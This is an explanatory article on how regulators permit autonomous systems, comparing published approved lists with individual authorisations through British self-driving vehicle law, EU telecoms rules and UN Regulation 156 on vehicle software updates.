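# Published approved lists and individual authorisation decisions for autonomous systems

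## Approved lists and individual authorisations: the basic terms

Autonomous systems are machines and software that act without a person directing each step. Governments control many of them by requiring permission before anyone sells or uses them. These include driverless cars, software that reads medical scans, delivery drones and, more recently, frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Permission takes two main forms. An authority can publish an approved list, and people may then use any product on it. It can also issue an individual authorisation, which covers one applicant's system or operation and usually has limits attached. Many schemes combine the two.

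A comparison of these forms has to establish which one lets an authority find out sooner that a system has changed since receiving permission, and what evidence each requires from the developer. Both questions matter more for software than for most older products, because a manufacturer can quickly change a machine's behaviour over a network long after the authority has examined it.

### What an approval does in law

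*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an agency's discretionary decision to allow something that a statute would otherwise prohibit. The statute must give the agency the power to make that decision, and the decision must be open to review in court. American administrative law classes certificates, registrations, charters and approvals together as "licenses", and any of them is a permit if it meets this definition. Permits fall between exemptions, where nobody needs permission, and prohibitions, where nobody can get it.

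A permit in this sense makes a use lawful. An approval can also allow a product to be sold or change who is liable. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by the official law-reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland (the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission), proposed that a self-driving car should need both an approval and an authorisation. The approval would allow the manufacturer to sell the car, and the authorisation would allow the car to drive itself and shift legal responsibility away from the person in the driving seat. While the system drove, that person would be immune from prosecution for speeding or dangerous driving, and the company that put the car forward for authorisation would answer to a regulator instead. A car with approval alone would be legal to buy, but its driver would still have to watch the road. Liability can also depend on a published list. Under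 the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, a British insurer pays the victims of a self-driving car directly if the car is on a list that the Secretary of State publishes.

### Permission for a class and permission for a named firm

Biber and Ruhl place permits on a spectrum, with general permits at one end and specific permits at the other. A general permit covers a whole class of activity, and anyone in the class may go ahead unless the agency withdraws the permission. Under a specific permit, nobody may act until the agency has approved their application. The choice largely determines when the agency does its work. For a general permit, it must judge the likely harm in advance, without a particular applicant in mind, and may see little or no paperwork afterwards. For specific permits, it sets up a procedure first and examines the facts as applications arrive.

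European telecommunications law uses both approved lists and individual authorisations. Under the European Union's *European Electronic Communications Code* (2018), a firm that wants to run a network or sell internet access needs only a general authorisation, a set of published rights and duties that covers every firm of the kind described. A member state may ask the firm to notify the regulator, but the firm can start as soon as it has sent the notice, without waiting for a decision. The notice contains at most eight items, including the firm's name, a contact person, a short description of the service and an expected starting date. The regulator may later ask for information to check that the firm is keeping to the conditions of the authorisation, but may not make entry to the market depend on it. The authorisation may include only conditions listed in an annex to the Code, and they must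 be proportionate and non-discriminatory.

Radio frequencies are harder, because transmitters on the same frequency can interfere with one another. Even here, the European Union's Code, Directive (EU) 2018/1972, makes the general authorisation the default, and member states may grant individual rights only where efficient use of the spectrum requires them. Under Article 48, a member state grants such a right to a particular firm on request. The firm then holds both the general authorisation to provide its service and an individual right to its frequency. To change the terms of either, the authority must give notice and normally allow at least four weeks for comments, unless the change is minor and the holder has agreed to it.

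The European Commission has proposed to replace the Code with a Digital Networks Act. In late October 2026, the bill had got no further than a report by the European Parliament's lead rapporteur. Stecher (2026), in *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, criticised that report for extending old telecoms duties to new kinds of firm.

A general authorisation describes a class rather than naming products, and each firm judges for itself whether it belongs. An approved list names its entries, so somebody has to decide on each one. For the manufacturer, that step can look much like applying for an individual authorisation, but once a product is on the list, any buyer may use it on the same terms without asking for permission.

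### Three kinds of published list

A web page headed "approved products" may be either an approved list in the strict sense or a register. On an approved list, the entry is the source of the permission, so the use becomes unlawful if the authority removes the entry. A register is a published record of permissions that an authority granted by separate decisions, so a product left off through a clerical error will usually still have its permission. The US list of AI-enabled medical devices is a register, and the FDA, which keeps it, calls it "not a comprehensive resource".

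The distinction between approved lists and individual authorisations can blur. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, whose authorisation provisions the official text marks as not yet in force, the Secretary of State decides on each vehicle or type and keeps a public register of the results. An authorisation takes effect only when it is entered in the register. A withdrawal takes effect when the Secretary of State issues a notice to the responsible company, or at a later time given in the notice, and the Secretary of State must then update the register "as soon as possible". The register could therefore briefly show an authorisation that is no longer in effect.

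Other lists name what people may not sell or use. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications in the United States, keeps a Covered List of equipment and services that Congress or a national security agency has found to pose an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans. Equipment that is not on such a list may still need an ordinary authorisation.

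An entry on the Covered List does not automatically undo existing permissions. In November 2022 the FCC adopted rules against new authorisations for listed equipment but left earlier ones in force, so dealers could keep selling older models. In June 2026 the FCC banned the import and marketing of equipment that it had authorised before the 2022 rules and that had joined the list by the end of 2024 (*Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment*, 2026). People who already own this equipment may keep using it. Some of it is listed only for certain uses, such as the security of government buildings, and dealers may still import and sell it for other uses. The list also keeps changing, and in August 2026 the FCC modified its entry on power inverters after a new determination by the Department of War.

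### Five features, and an invented delivery robot

Five features are enough to describe most schemes: the unit of approval, the evidence, the conditions, the rule for updates, and suspension or withdrawal. In an invented example, a company builds a six-wheeled robot that carries groceries along pavements at up to 6 km/h. One country's transport authority publishes an approved list of delivery robots, while the authority in a neighbouring country decides on each operator's application.

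The unit of approval is what the permission covers, which may be a product type, a feature, a software version, an operator or an operation. One authority's list might name a model of delivery robot, which any shop could then buy and send out. Another authority might allow one supermarket to run forty robots in two districts of one city. Listing by model resembles type approval, as used for ordinary cars, in which an authority approves a design and the manufacturer may then sell every unit built to it. This works as long as units of a type behave alike. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State to describe a type so that one assessment will hold equally for every vehicle within it. Two robots with the same wheels and sensors but different software may not meet that standard, and a list entry that names only the hardware can cover behaviour that nobody has examined.

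To get the robot listed, the company might submit results from fixed tests, showing for instance that it stops within half a metre and detects a pushchair. Some schemes require only a self-declaration, the developer's own statement that its product meets a published standard. An applicant for an individual authorisation may instead have to present a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission note that the nuclear, oil and gas industries already rely on safety cases. In their proposal, the applicant has some freedom to choose its own mix of tests, and the regulator can run more. The argument has to fit the operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the developer intends the system to work. For the robot, that could be paved footways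 in daylight, without snow.

Fixed tests make products easy to compare. A safety case can address a specific local hazard, such as a street where the pavement narrows beside a bus stop, but the authority needs staff who can tell a good argument from a bad one. Case-by-case applications also cost more to prepare. Biber and Ruhl point out that these fixed costs burden small firms most, and that a firm which already holds a permit has an advantage because it has already collected most of the information.

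A condition is a limit or continuing duty that comes with the permission. Conditions on a list are normally the same for everyone who uses the product, such as a speed limit of 6 km/h or a ban on use in snow. An authority that decides applications individually can tailor them. It might keep a supermarket's robots away from a particular school between eight and nine in the morning, require one remote operator for every ten robots, and ask for a report within a day of any collision. Conditions differ from the operational design domain, which is the set of circumstances for which the company designs the robot. The authority decides where the robot may actually go, and it can allow a much narrower range of circumstances than the design does.

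Suppose the company then releases software that lets the robot cross roads without waiting for a remote operator. Whether the authority hears of this depends on the scheme's test for a material change, meaning one large enough to need notice or fresh approval. If the list entry names the software version, every updated robot is off the list until the authority adds the new version, even if the update is only a small security fix. If the entry names only the model, the company may be able to release the update lawfully without notifying the authority. An individual authorisation does not guarantee notice either, because the supermarket has to report the change only if the rules or the authorisation's conditions require it.

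A pre-agreed change plan is one way to ease the choice. It is a set of future changes, with tests and limits, that the authority approves together with the original system. The robot's maker could then retrain its obstacle detector at any time, provided each new version passed the same tests and the top speed did not change. Letting the robot cross roads unaided would fall outside the plan. The review lag is the time between a change reaching users and the authority assessing it. The lag is zero if the authority assesses every change before release, and it has no upper limit if nobody has to report changes to the authority.

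The last feature is how the authority can suspend or withdraw permission, for example after a robot knocks someone over. Suspension stops the permission for a time and withdrawal ends it. If the authority removes the model from its approved list, every shop loses its permission, including shops whose robots have never hit anyone. Under individual authorisation, the authority can stop only the supermarket involved or confine its robots to one district, but other operators may be running the same model with the same fault. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State may suspend an authorisation while investigating a suspicion, for example that a vehicle has broken a traffic rule.

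Broad permissions can be slow to cancel. According to Biber and Ruhl, revoking a general permit altogether may require a public hearing or public comment, and if users never had to give notice, the agency does not know who they are. An authority that publishes an approved list but keeps no record of buyers would have the same problem.

### Risk, variation and software

Biber and Ruhl also recommend general permits for activities that carry little risk and vary little from one instance to the next, specific permits where both risk and variation are high, and something in between for mixed cases. They allow exceptions, for instance where individual applications would shut out small businesses or where the agency has no real need for new information, but they advise against moving towards general permits for political convenience alone. Under this rule, the grocery robot probably belongs in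 the middle, because a light machine at walking pace does limited harm but streets vary a great deal.

Their rule addresses variation between one instance of an activity and another, but not variation over time within a single instance. Software adds this second kind, because the same robot on the same street can behave differently from one day to the next. A specific application describes the system in detail to the authority as it was on the day the company applied, and an approved list is only as current as its last revision. How soon the authority learns of a later change depends on the update rule, and schemes of either form can have a strict one or none.

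## How Britain replaced a list of self-driving vehicles with authorisation

Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* set up an approved list of self-driving vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* replaces the list with a decision on each vehicle or type, and places continuing duties on a named company. The government plans to have the new system fully in place in the second half of 2027. The list remains the law until the relevant provisions come into force.

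### The list in the 2018 Act

Section 1 of the 2018 Act, in force since 21 April 2021, requires the Secretary of State to prepare a list of self-driving vehicles and keep it up to date. A vehicle belongs on the list if the Secretary of State considers it designed to be capable of safely driving itself in at least some circumstances, and if it can lawfully be used that way on at least some British roads or public places. Under the Act, a vehicle is driving itself when nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it.

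Listing makes the insurer directly liable for accidents that the vehicle causes while driving itself, so a victim need not prove that anyone was at fault. The cover includes the person in the driving seat, whom compulsory motor insurance usually leaves out. As the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission explain, the insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. The policy may exclude an insured person who fails to install a software update that they know, or ought to know, is safety-critical. The Act therefore gave motorists a reason to install updates, but it did not oblige manufacturers to produce them.

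For insurance purposes the list was an approved list in the strict sense, because the insurer's direct liability depended on the vehicle being listed. It is less clear that listing also gave drivers permission to stop watching the road, because section 1 makes lawful use a test for listing rather than a result of it. The Department for Transport nevertheless said, in an answer republished by the website Parallel Parliament, that only listed vehicles could legally be used without supervision.

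The Act lets the Secretary of State identify vehicles by type, by details in their registration documents or "in some other way", which is probably broad enough to cover a software version. But entries on the official web page, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), would record only a model or variant, to help officials decide which individual cars to register as self-driving. The page also warned that a listed car might have functions, such as cruise control, that were not self-driving, and left users to work out which were. Approval therefore applied to the vehicle, although safety depends on a particular feature working in particular conditions.

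Section 1 gave the Secretary of State no power to attach conditions to an entry. It did not make any company responsible for a vehicle after listing, and it created no continuing duty to report problems or keep the vehicle safe. Manufacturers still had duties under other laws, such as those on type approval.

In practice, getting onto the list would have required an individual decision. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, last updated in May 2026, sets out the procedure. The page covers systems that steer a car and control its speed within a lane on motorway-type roads. A car "should" qualify for the list if its system has approval under the relevant UN regulation and its operational design domain includes the United Kingdom, but the agency, which approves vehicles on the government's behalf, still reviews each case.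 It looks for evidence that the car can follow British traffic rules and that the manufacturer has tested the system enough in Britain, and it asks how investigators can download the car's record of when the system was in use.

The agency also foresaw that a manufacturer might add self-driving to cars already on the road through a software update. The manufacturer then has to explain how it will get the owner's consent and how it will tell the owner to update the car's registration and inform the insurer. A list entry that named only the model could not have shown which cars had received the update.

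No vehicle has ever appeared on the list. The official page went online on 20 April 2022 and still had no entries in May 2026. HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) describes a House of Lords amendment that requires the Secretary of State to report, within two years of the first list, on how effective it is to classify vehicles by list. The 2024 Act deletes that requirement along with the list, so the government will probably never publish such a report.

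### What the Law Commissions recommended

The two commissions consulted three times between 2018 and 2020 and received 404 written responses. In their 2022 report, they gave two main reasons for a separate authorisation stage.

One reason for the change was criminal responsibility. A decision that frees the person in the driving seat from blame for the driving has to take account of British traffic law, whereas technical approval is largely international. Under a 1958 UN agreement, Britain must accept approvals from other member countries and may not repeat their tests. But a foreign authority might know too little about British road rules to judge whether a car can follow them. Authorisation would let a British authority judge this without repeating the technical checks.

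The other reason was that a company had to be responsible for the car throughout the car's life. That company would have to keep the car safe and lawful, report safety data and respond to the regulator, so someone had to examine the company as well as the car.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wrote very little about the list itself. They recommended replacing it because, once authorisation existed, a separate listing process would "no longer be necessary". They did not argue that listing had failed, and they had no record to judge because no vehicles had been listed. They wanted to keep the insurance rules that depended on the list, and described the 2018 Act as "good enough for now".

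The list's other weaknesses are therefore inferences from its text. Its entries carried no conditions, so the Secretary of State could not confine a listed car to dry weather or particular roads. The list also made no company responsible for a car, so nobody had to tell the government when the car's behaviour changed. These inferences fit the commissions' reasoning, but they are criticisms of this list more than of lists in general, because Parliament could have added conditions and a responsible company to each entry. The result would have looked much like the register it later created.

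### From technical approval to the register

Under the new system, a vehicle first needs technical approval before anyone can sell it. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes this as a check on technical safety, environmental and other performance standards. Most manufacturers obtain type approval for a design, but small production runs and single vehicles have other routes. The Vehicle Certification Agency will handle both technical approval and authorisation.

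The commissions first considered letting a developer seek approval for a driving system separately from any vehicle and then fit it to other firms' cars. Several respondents objected. The developer Five AI pointed out that small changes to the control system or sensor positions can affect how the whole vehicle performs. The commissions accepted this and recommended that the authorities always assess the system as part of a vehicle.

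The second step is the self-driving test in section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The vehicle must have a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. It travels legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The Secretary of State assesses the vehicle for the places and circumstances in which it is meant to drive itself, so a car may pass for motorways but fail for city streets.

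The Secretary of State must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when judging safety. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the first version, and nobody can authorise a vehicle until it takes effect. The government published a draft in June 2026 in its *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation*. The Act requires the principles to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and the government proposed to set the standard no higher than that. This level is already safer than the average for human drivers, which includes people who are drunk or distracted.

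Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard was too low for machines. The government replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that a higher standard would add requirements to those in a planned UN regulation on automated driving. It instead chose to describe behaviour that examiners can test. The draft principles cover vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions, and the government added a principle that the vehicle must keep within the limits of its authorisation.

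The third step is to identify the features that pass. For each one, the authorisation must specify how to switch it on and off, the locations and circumstances in which it meets the test, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who can take over when the car signals them to. One car might have a motorway feature that needs such a person and a parking feature that does not. If there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Approval therefore covers a vehicle or type together with its named features, each within stated limits, rather than just a model name.

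Every authorisation must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", the company responsible for the vehicle. It may be the manufacturer, a software developer or a joint venture. Ministers must set requirements designed to ensure that the entity is of good repute, in good financial standing and competent. They can also attach conditions to an individual authorisation.

The authorisation then goes on a public register, which must name the company. From that point the insurer's direct liability applies, because the 2024 Act amends the 2018 Act to refer to authorised vehicles instead of listed ones. Britain will still publish a record, but each entry will reflect a separate decision with its own limits.

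### The evidence and the duty of candour

The Act's sections on authorisation leave the form and content of applications to regulations and do not mention a safety case or an equality assessment. The fullest account of the evidence is therefore still in the commissions' recommendations, under which an applicant would present proof of technical approval, a safety case, an equality impact assessment and evidence that it could carry out its continuing duties.

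The safety case matters because statistics cannot show before launch whether a vehicle is safe enough. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission cite modelling by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. RAND estimated that automated cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before the number of deaths could show, at 95% confidence, a fatality rate 20% below the US average. An applicant would therefore have to argue from road trials, track tests and simulations that the vehicle can handle all likely situations. For very rare ones, such as an aircraft landing on a motorway, the authority would have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

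The equality assessment would cover risks that may not show up in an overall safety figure. For example, a developer might have tested too few situations involving wheelchairs, or its system might fail to recognise some pedestrians. The commissions first suggested that a company should have enough money to respond to the regulator's notices, pay fines and organise a recall. Some respondents feared that this would exclude small firms, and the commissions agreed that suitable insurance could replace cash reserves.

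Much of this evidence comes from the applicant, so the commissions recommended a duty of candour backed by criminal law. They wanted a senior person to sign the safety case and take steps to check that it was correct and complete. The Act allows ministers to require a company to nominate such an individual. It also makes it an offence for a company to give the Secretary of State false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold safety-relevant information it is required to provide. The maximum prison sentence is five years. If the company commits the offence, the nominated individual does too, unless that person can prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

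The maximum sentence rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. The commissions gave the example of a company that hides poor results from night-time tests with a cyclist and a pedestrian. In their view, the company should be held responsible for a fatal crash into a tree at night if the same sensor fault caused it, but not for a death in daylight.

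None of these offences applied to the 2018 list. The agency also relied on manufacturers' documents when it reviewed vehicles for listing, but section 1 created no penalty for misleading ones.

### Software updates

The commissions wanted the responsible company to make updates whenever necessary or required by the regulator, including to keep up with changes in the road rules. The duty in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is broader. Ministers must impose requirements designed to give the company general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle "continues to satisfy the self-driving test". A company could hardly do that for long without updating its software, and it would also fail in that duty if an update made the vehicle unsafe.

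This duty concerns the result and does not settle which updates the authority must see beforehand. The sections on authorisation contain no test for a material change and do not require an authorisation to name a software version. If a company wanted to extend a motorway feature to other fast roads, the car would fall outside the circumstances in its authorisation, so the company would need the Secretary of State to vary it. The varied authorisation must be one that the Secretary of State could have granted from scratch, so the extended feature would have to pass the full test. But if an update changed how the same car judges gaps between vehicles on the same motorways, every detail that the Act requires in the authorisation would still be correct, even though the car might behave quite differently.

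Regulations and individual conditions could close this gap, for instance by requiring the company to report such updates in advance. The Department for Transport sought evidence for the regulations between December 2025 and March 2026. Its plan relies heavily on monitoring after launch, when a regulator will check that vehicles still drive safely and legally. Some respondents on the safety principles wanted these to cover continuing safety and require software updates. The government replied in June 2026 that other parts of the framework could better address many of the issues they raised. UN rules on software updates also apply at type approval, but they serve a different purpose from a British decision on who is responsible for the driving.

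### Variation, suspension and urgent action

The Secretary of State can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the company agrees. Without agreement, the Secretary of State must normally be satisfied that the vehicle or company has not met a requirement, that the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction, or that it no longer passes the self-driving test in all its authorised locations and circumstances. Suspicion of one of these grounds is enough to suspend the authorisation, or change it temporarily, during an enquiry.

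The 2024 Act's ground for action based on the self-driving test is much stricter than the test for the 2018 list. A car qualified for the list if it could drive itself safely in at least some circumstances, so one that became dangerous at roadworks but stayed safe elsewhere would still have met the test. Under the 2024 Act, failure at roadworks is a ground for action if the authorisation covers roadworks. The Secretary of State can then remove roadworks from the authorisation and leave the rest in place.

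Under Schedule 1, the Secretary of State must normally send the company a notice with the proposed action, the reasons and a deadline for reply, and must consider the reply before deciding. If the matter is too urgent for this, the Secretary of State can immediately suspend the authorisation or temporarily vary it, but cannot permanently withdraw it. The notice must still give reasons, and the Secretary of State must consider the company's reply as soon as reasonably practicable afterwards. The company can appeal to a tribunal, for example on the ground that the infraction never happened or that the decision was unreasonable. If the company has ceased to exist, the Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw the authorisation by publishing a notice.

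A suspension immediately removes the legal protection of a user-in-charge from the person in the driving seat. Someone unaware of the suspension might carry on reading while legally responsible for the driving. Ministers must therefore impose requirements designed to make this less likely, though the Act does not specify how. A company might display a warning on the dashboard or switch the feature off remotely.

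A single traffic infraction gives the Secretary of State these powers, but the commissions did not expect a severe response every time. They advised against withdrawing an authorisation over incidents within the accepted level of risk, unless the evidence suggested that repeated incidents would put the vehicle below the overall standard. The Act also allows compliance notices and fines for lesser failures.

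### Passenger permits and the first London service

One part of the new system is already in use. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to run automated passenger services. The commissions had recommended interim permits like these because taxi and bus law assumes that a responsible person is on board. Some firms might exploit the gaps this leaves for driverless services, while others might stay away for fear of needing licences they could not get. Early services would also produce evidence for permanent rules on matters such as protecting passengers from one another and helping disabled people into the car.

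A permit is an individual authorisation for a service. Before granting one, the national authority must consult the traffic authorities and emergency services that it expects the service to affect substantially. It must also consider how much the service would improve understanding of what older and disabled passengers need. Every permit must require the holder to publish reports on how it meets those needs and protects passengers. The commissions suggested that other conditions might limit the number of vehicles, the area or the time of day. A service that resembles a taxi or private hire service also needs consent, and the commissions wanted the local licensing authority to decide whether to give it.

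Popa (2026) reported in *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May* that the technology company Wayve and the ride-hailing company Uber began carrying paying passengers on 3 September, in London's first commercial service. The cars operate under ordinary private hire licences from Transport for London, not under a permit. A licensed driver must therefore sit in the driver's seat, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey, even while software drives. At that date, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process.

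The choice makes sense for a service that still has a driver, because a permit's main legal benefit is to lift taxi, private hire and bus rules that do not suit a vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat. The private hire route also let the companies start charging fares while the permit system was still untried. But they had to pay for a driver in every car and could not test how passengers manage without one.

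### Is authorisation slower than a list?

Developers have some reason to fear that authorisation will be slower than the list. It adds a second examination after technical approval, and the government will have taken more than three years to put the Act, passed in May 2024, fully into effect. Even for pilot schemes, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* tells companies to expect substantial discussions with three government bodies before applying. The list looked quicker because the agency expected cars with the right UN approval to qualify. The government also takes delay seriously, and one of its reasons for rejecting a higher safety standard in June 2026 was that extra requirements would slow authorisation and postpone the safety benefits of automated cars.

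The British list was no faster in practice. It was still empty five years after section 1 came into force, and manufacturers would have faced a case-by-case review anyway. The empty list is weak evidence about speed, however, because there may have been no suitable car to list.

Much of the wait until 2027 is for principles and regulations that the government has to prepare only once. After that, a manufacturer can obtain one authorisation for a whole type of vehicle, and the commissions expected that the agency might process technical approval and authorisation in parallel. Nobody yet knows how long each application will take.

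Updates could cause more delay than first applications. If the agency had to approve every new software version, a company with an urgent safety fix would have to wait while its customers kept using the faulty version. If companies had to apply only when a feature or its permitted circumstances changed, they could release most fixes at once, but the regulator might discover a harmful update only after vehicles were using it. Regulators would face the same choice with a list whose entries named software versions. Britain's list would have avoided the delay only because its entries named models, so a new software version would not have needed a new entry.

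## Vehicle type approval and the identification of software updates

Most self-driving cars will need type approval before they reach Britain's authorisation stage. The procedure dates from a time when a car's behaviour hardly changed after it left the factory. Manufacturers now alter steering, braking and driving software over a mobile connection, and regulators have had to decide which of these changes need new approval.

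### One design, any number of cars

The manufacturer sends a national approval authority a description of the design and supplies a sample vehicle. A technical service, a laboratory or inspection body appointed by the authority, tests the sample. Steering, brakes, lights and other systems each need approval under their own regulation, and a whole-vehicle approval combines these approvals. The manufacturer then certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type. The authority checks production from time to time but does not examine every car.

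Type approval is legally an individual decision on one manufacturer's design, but for dealers and buyers it works much like an entry on an approved list.

Production checks compare new cars with the approved sample, so they cannot detect changes made after a car is sold. A car built in 2024 may be running 2026 steering software that nobody tested on the sample. Type approval law covers the design, while registration law covers the individual car on the road. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, pointed out that an authority might extend a design's approval to new software, yet national law might not allow that software in cars already registered. Zastrow wanted governments to harmonise their laws so that these cars could receive such updates.

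Another difficulty is that UN regulations have a procedure for closing an approval once the manufacturer stops building the type, but owners may need updates for many years afterwards. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a May 2026 proposal that would amend 13 UN regulations, including those on steering and lane keeping, so that manufacturers could still extend an approval to update cars already on the road.

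### Regulation 156, step by step

The main international rules on vehicle software updates are in *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), which governments agreed in a forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Authorities examine how the manufacturer manages updates rather than each update, but the manufacturer must go back to them when an update affects an approved system. In the European Union, the regulation has applied since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers send out updates that affect approved features, and since July 2024 to all new vehicle types.

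The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the set of procedures by which it prepares and delivers updates. It must show that it can identify every software version in an approved system, find the vehicles that need an update, check that the update suits them and trace its effects on other systems. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes the assessment as audit-based, with interviews as well as documents. A certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw it. If the certificate expires without being withdrawn, existing vehicle approvals stay valid.

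Each vehicle type then needs its own approval for the way it receives updates. The authority tests a vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. For example, if an over-the-air update fails halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must also be able to tell the user before an update what it is for and which functions it changes.

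The RXSWIN, short for "RX Software Identification Number", links software to an approval. The X stands for the number of a regulation. The testing company UL Solutions gives the example of steering, which falls under UN Regulation No. 79. The steering identifier would begin with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's number for that version of the software. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer keeps a register of all the software versions covered by each identifier, with check values that would reveal tampering.

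UL Solutions advises giving every software version its own identifier. UNECE requires a new identifier (RXSWIN) only if a software modification leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval, so two cars showing the same RXSWIN may be running different software.

Before releasing an update, the manufacturer assesses whether it will affect any approved system, or any other system the car needs to operate safely, and whether it will change the parameters on which an approval rests. It also checks whether the update adds, alters or enables functions that were absent or switched off at approval, and whether the old test results still cover the modified car. The manufacturer records its answers and whether it sought approval for the update.

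If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer notifies the authority that granted it. The authority may accept that the modified type still complies, or ask the technical service for a further test report. It can then extend the approval, give the extension a number and inform the other countries that apply the regulation. The extension comes under the regulation for the affected system, such as steering, because an approval under Regulation 156 covers only the process for making updates.

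### An update that needs an extension and one that does not

A hypothetical car has an automated lane keeping system for motorways and is approved under UN Regulation No. 157. The manufacturer declared a top speed of 60 km/h for the system.

The manufacturer writes an update that raises this limit to 90 km/h. The approval documents give the old speed, and the technical service never tested the system above it, so the manufacturer needs an extension of the approval before it sends out the update. The authority would probably want new tests at higher speeds, including tests of how the car responds to stationary obstacles and vehicles cutting in. If the car passes, the authority grants the extension, and the manufacturer assigns a new identifier and tells owners about the new limit.

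A month later, the manufacturer fixes a fault that stops the music player resuming after a phone call. It checks that the player shares no software with the driving system and that the fix is compatible with the cars due to receive it. Because the fix changes no approved feature, the manufacturer keeps the same identifier, records its reasoning and sends the fix without contacting the authority.

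Suppose a manufacturer retrains the software that recognises motorcycles ahead. The sensors, top speed and declared functions stay the same, and the new version passes all the original tests on the manufacturer's own track. It might still brake later than the old version for a motorcycle in heavy rain, which those tests did not cover. Engineers could reasonably disagree about whether the old results still apply, and Regulation 156 sets no numerical threshold that would settle the question.

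### The manufacturer's own judgement

The scheme's weak point is that the authority normally learns of an update only if the manufacturer considers it a material change. The manufacturer has a reason to decide that it is not, because an extension takes time and may require tests. A wrong decision may also be an honest mistake. In the motorcycle example, the people who judge whether the update matters are likely to have the same blind spots as those who tested it.

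The manufacturer must keep a record of every update and give it to the authority on request, so an investigator can later find out why the manufacturer did not seek approval. But someone has to request the record, and an audit every three years can cover only a sample of the manufacturer's decisions.

The regulation gives the authority more regular notice when a manufacturer does not store the identifier in the car. The manufacturer must then declare its software versions to the authority and revise the declaration each time they change. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a working paper that proposes to delete the duty to declare every change, on the grounds that manufacturers will in any case have to declare versions under each regulation subject to updates.

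Dividing the work between authorities can make checking harder. In March 2026 Germany reported a case in which problems with assessment and enforcement arose because one authority had certified the manufacturer's update system and another had approved the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs records Germany's proposal that the same authority should do both. Britain replied that this would have huge consequences for firms that use several authorities, because a management system covers the manufacturer's whole organisation. It preferred better exchange of information in the short term. Such exchange would help an authority to question a manufacturer's judgement, but the authority would still have to know that there was something to question.

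The practical argument for leaving the first decision to the manufacturer is that requiring an extension for every update would delay fixes for little benefit. A modern car has many computers, and most updates to them have nothing to do with an approved feature. Regulation 156 has no equivalent of the pre-agreed change plans used for medical software.

### From fixed tests to the safety case

The more a car's safety depends on software, the less a single set of tests can show about it. Regulation 157 could rely heavily on track tests because it covers a narrow task, with few enough situations to test the main ones directly. The tests check, for instance, whether the car stays in its lane, follows the vehicle ahead at a safe distance, stops for an obstacle and copes when another vehicle cuts in. The authority also examines the manufacturer's safety documents.

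A driverless shuttle in a city meets far more situations, so *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) also requires other kinds of evidence. As adopted, it covered vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, on a fixed route between two points, or while parking in a chosen facility.

It keeps some exact pass marks. One concerns a vehicle that cuts in front of the automated one. The automated vehicle must avoid a crash if the time to collision, measured once the other vehicle is 30 cm into the lane, is above this value:

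v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β the available braking deceleration, ρ the time before braking starts and τ the time it takes to reach full braking. For an ordinary car the regulation assumes 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 30 km/h the result is 0.94 seconds. For a shuttle with standing passengers, which cannot brake as hard without throwing them over, it is 1.9 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

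The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests. It chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curve, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the system to a known test. Lane keeping and collision avoidance are tested on a track. Driving at junctions and roundabouts and obedience to local traffic rules are tested on real roads. Simulation can add to these tests but cannot replace them.

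For everything else, the manufacturer has to argue that the system is safe. It describes the operational design domain, analyses the hazards, including failures of the system's own parts, and shows how the system deals with each. This is in effect a safety case, though the regulation calls the central part a "safety concept". The manufacturer must show that the vehicle adds no risk compared with a human driver, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The authority spot-checks the argument and can inspect confidential analysis at the manufacturer's premises.

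The regulation suggests an overall limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, although a manufacturer may justify another measure. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving ten hours a day would need almost two years to accumulate that many hours, so testing before launch could not verify that a system meets the limit.

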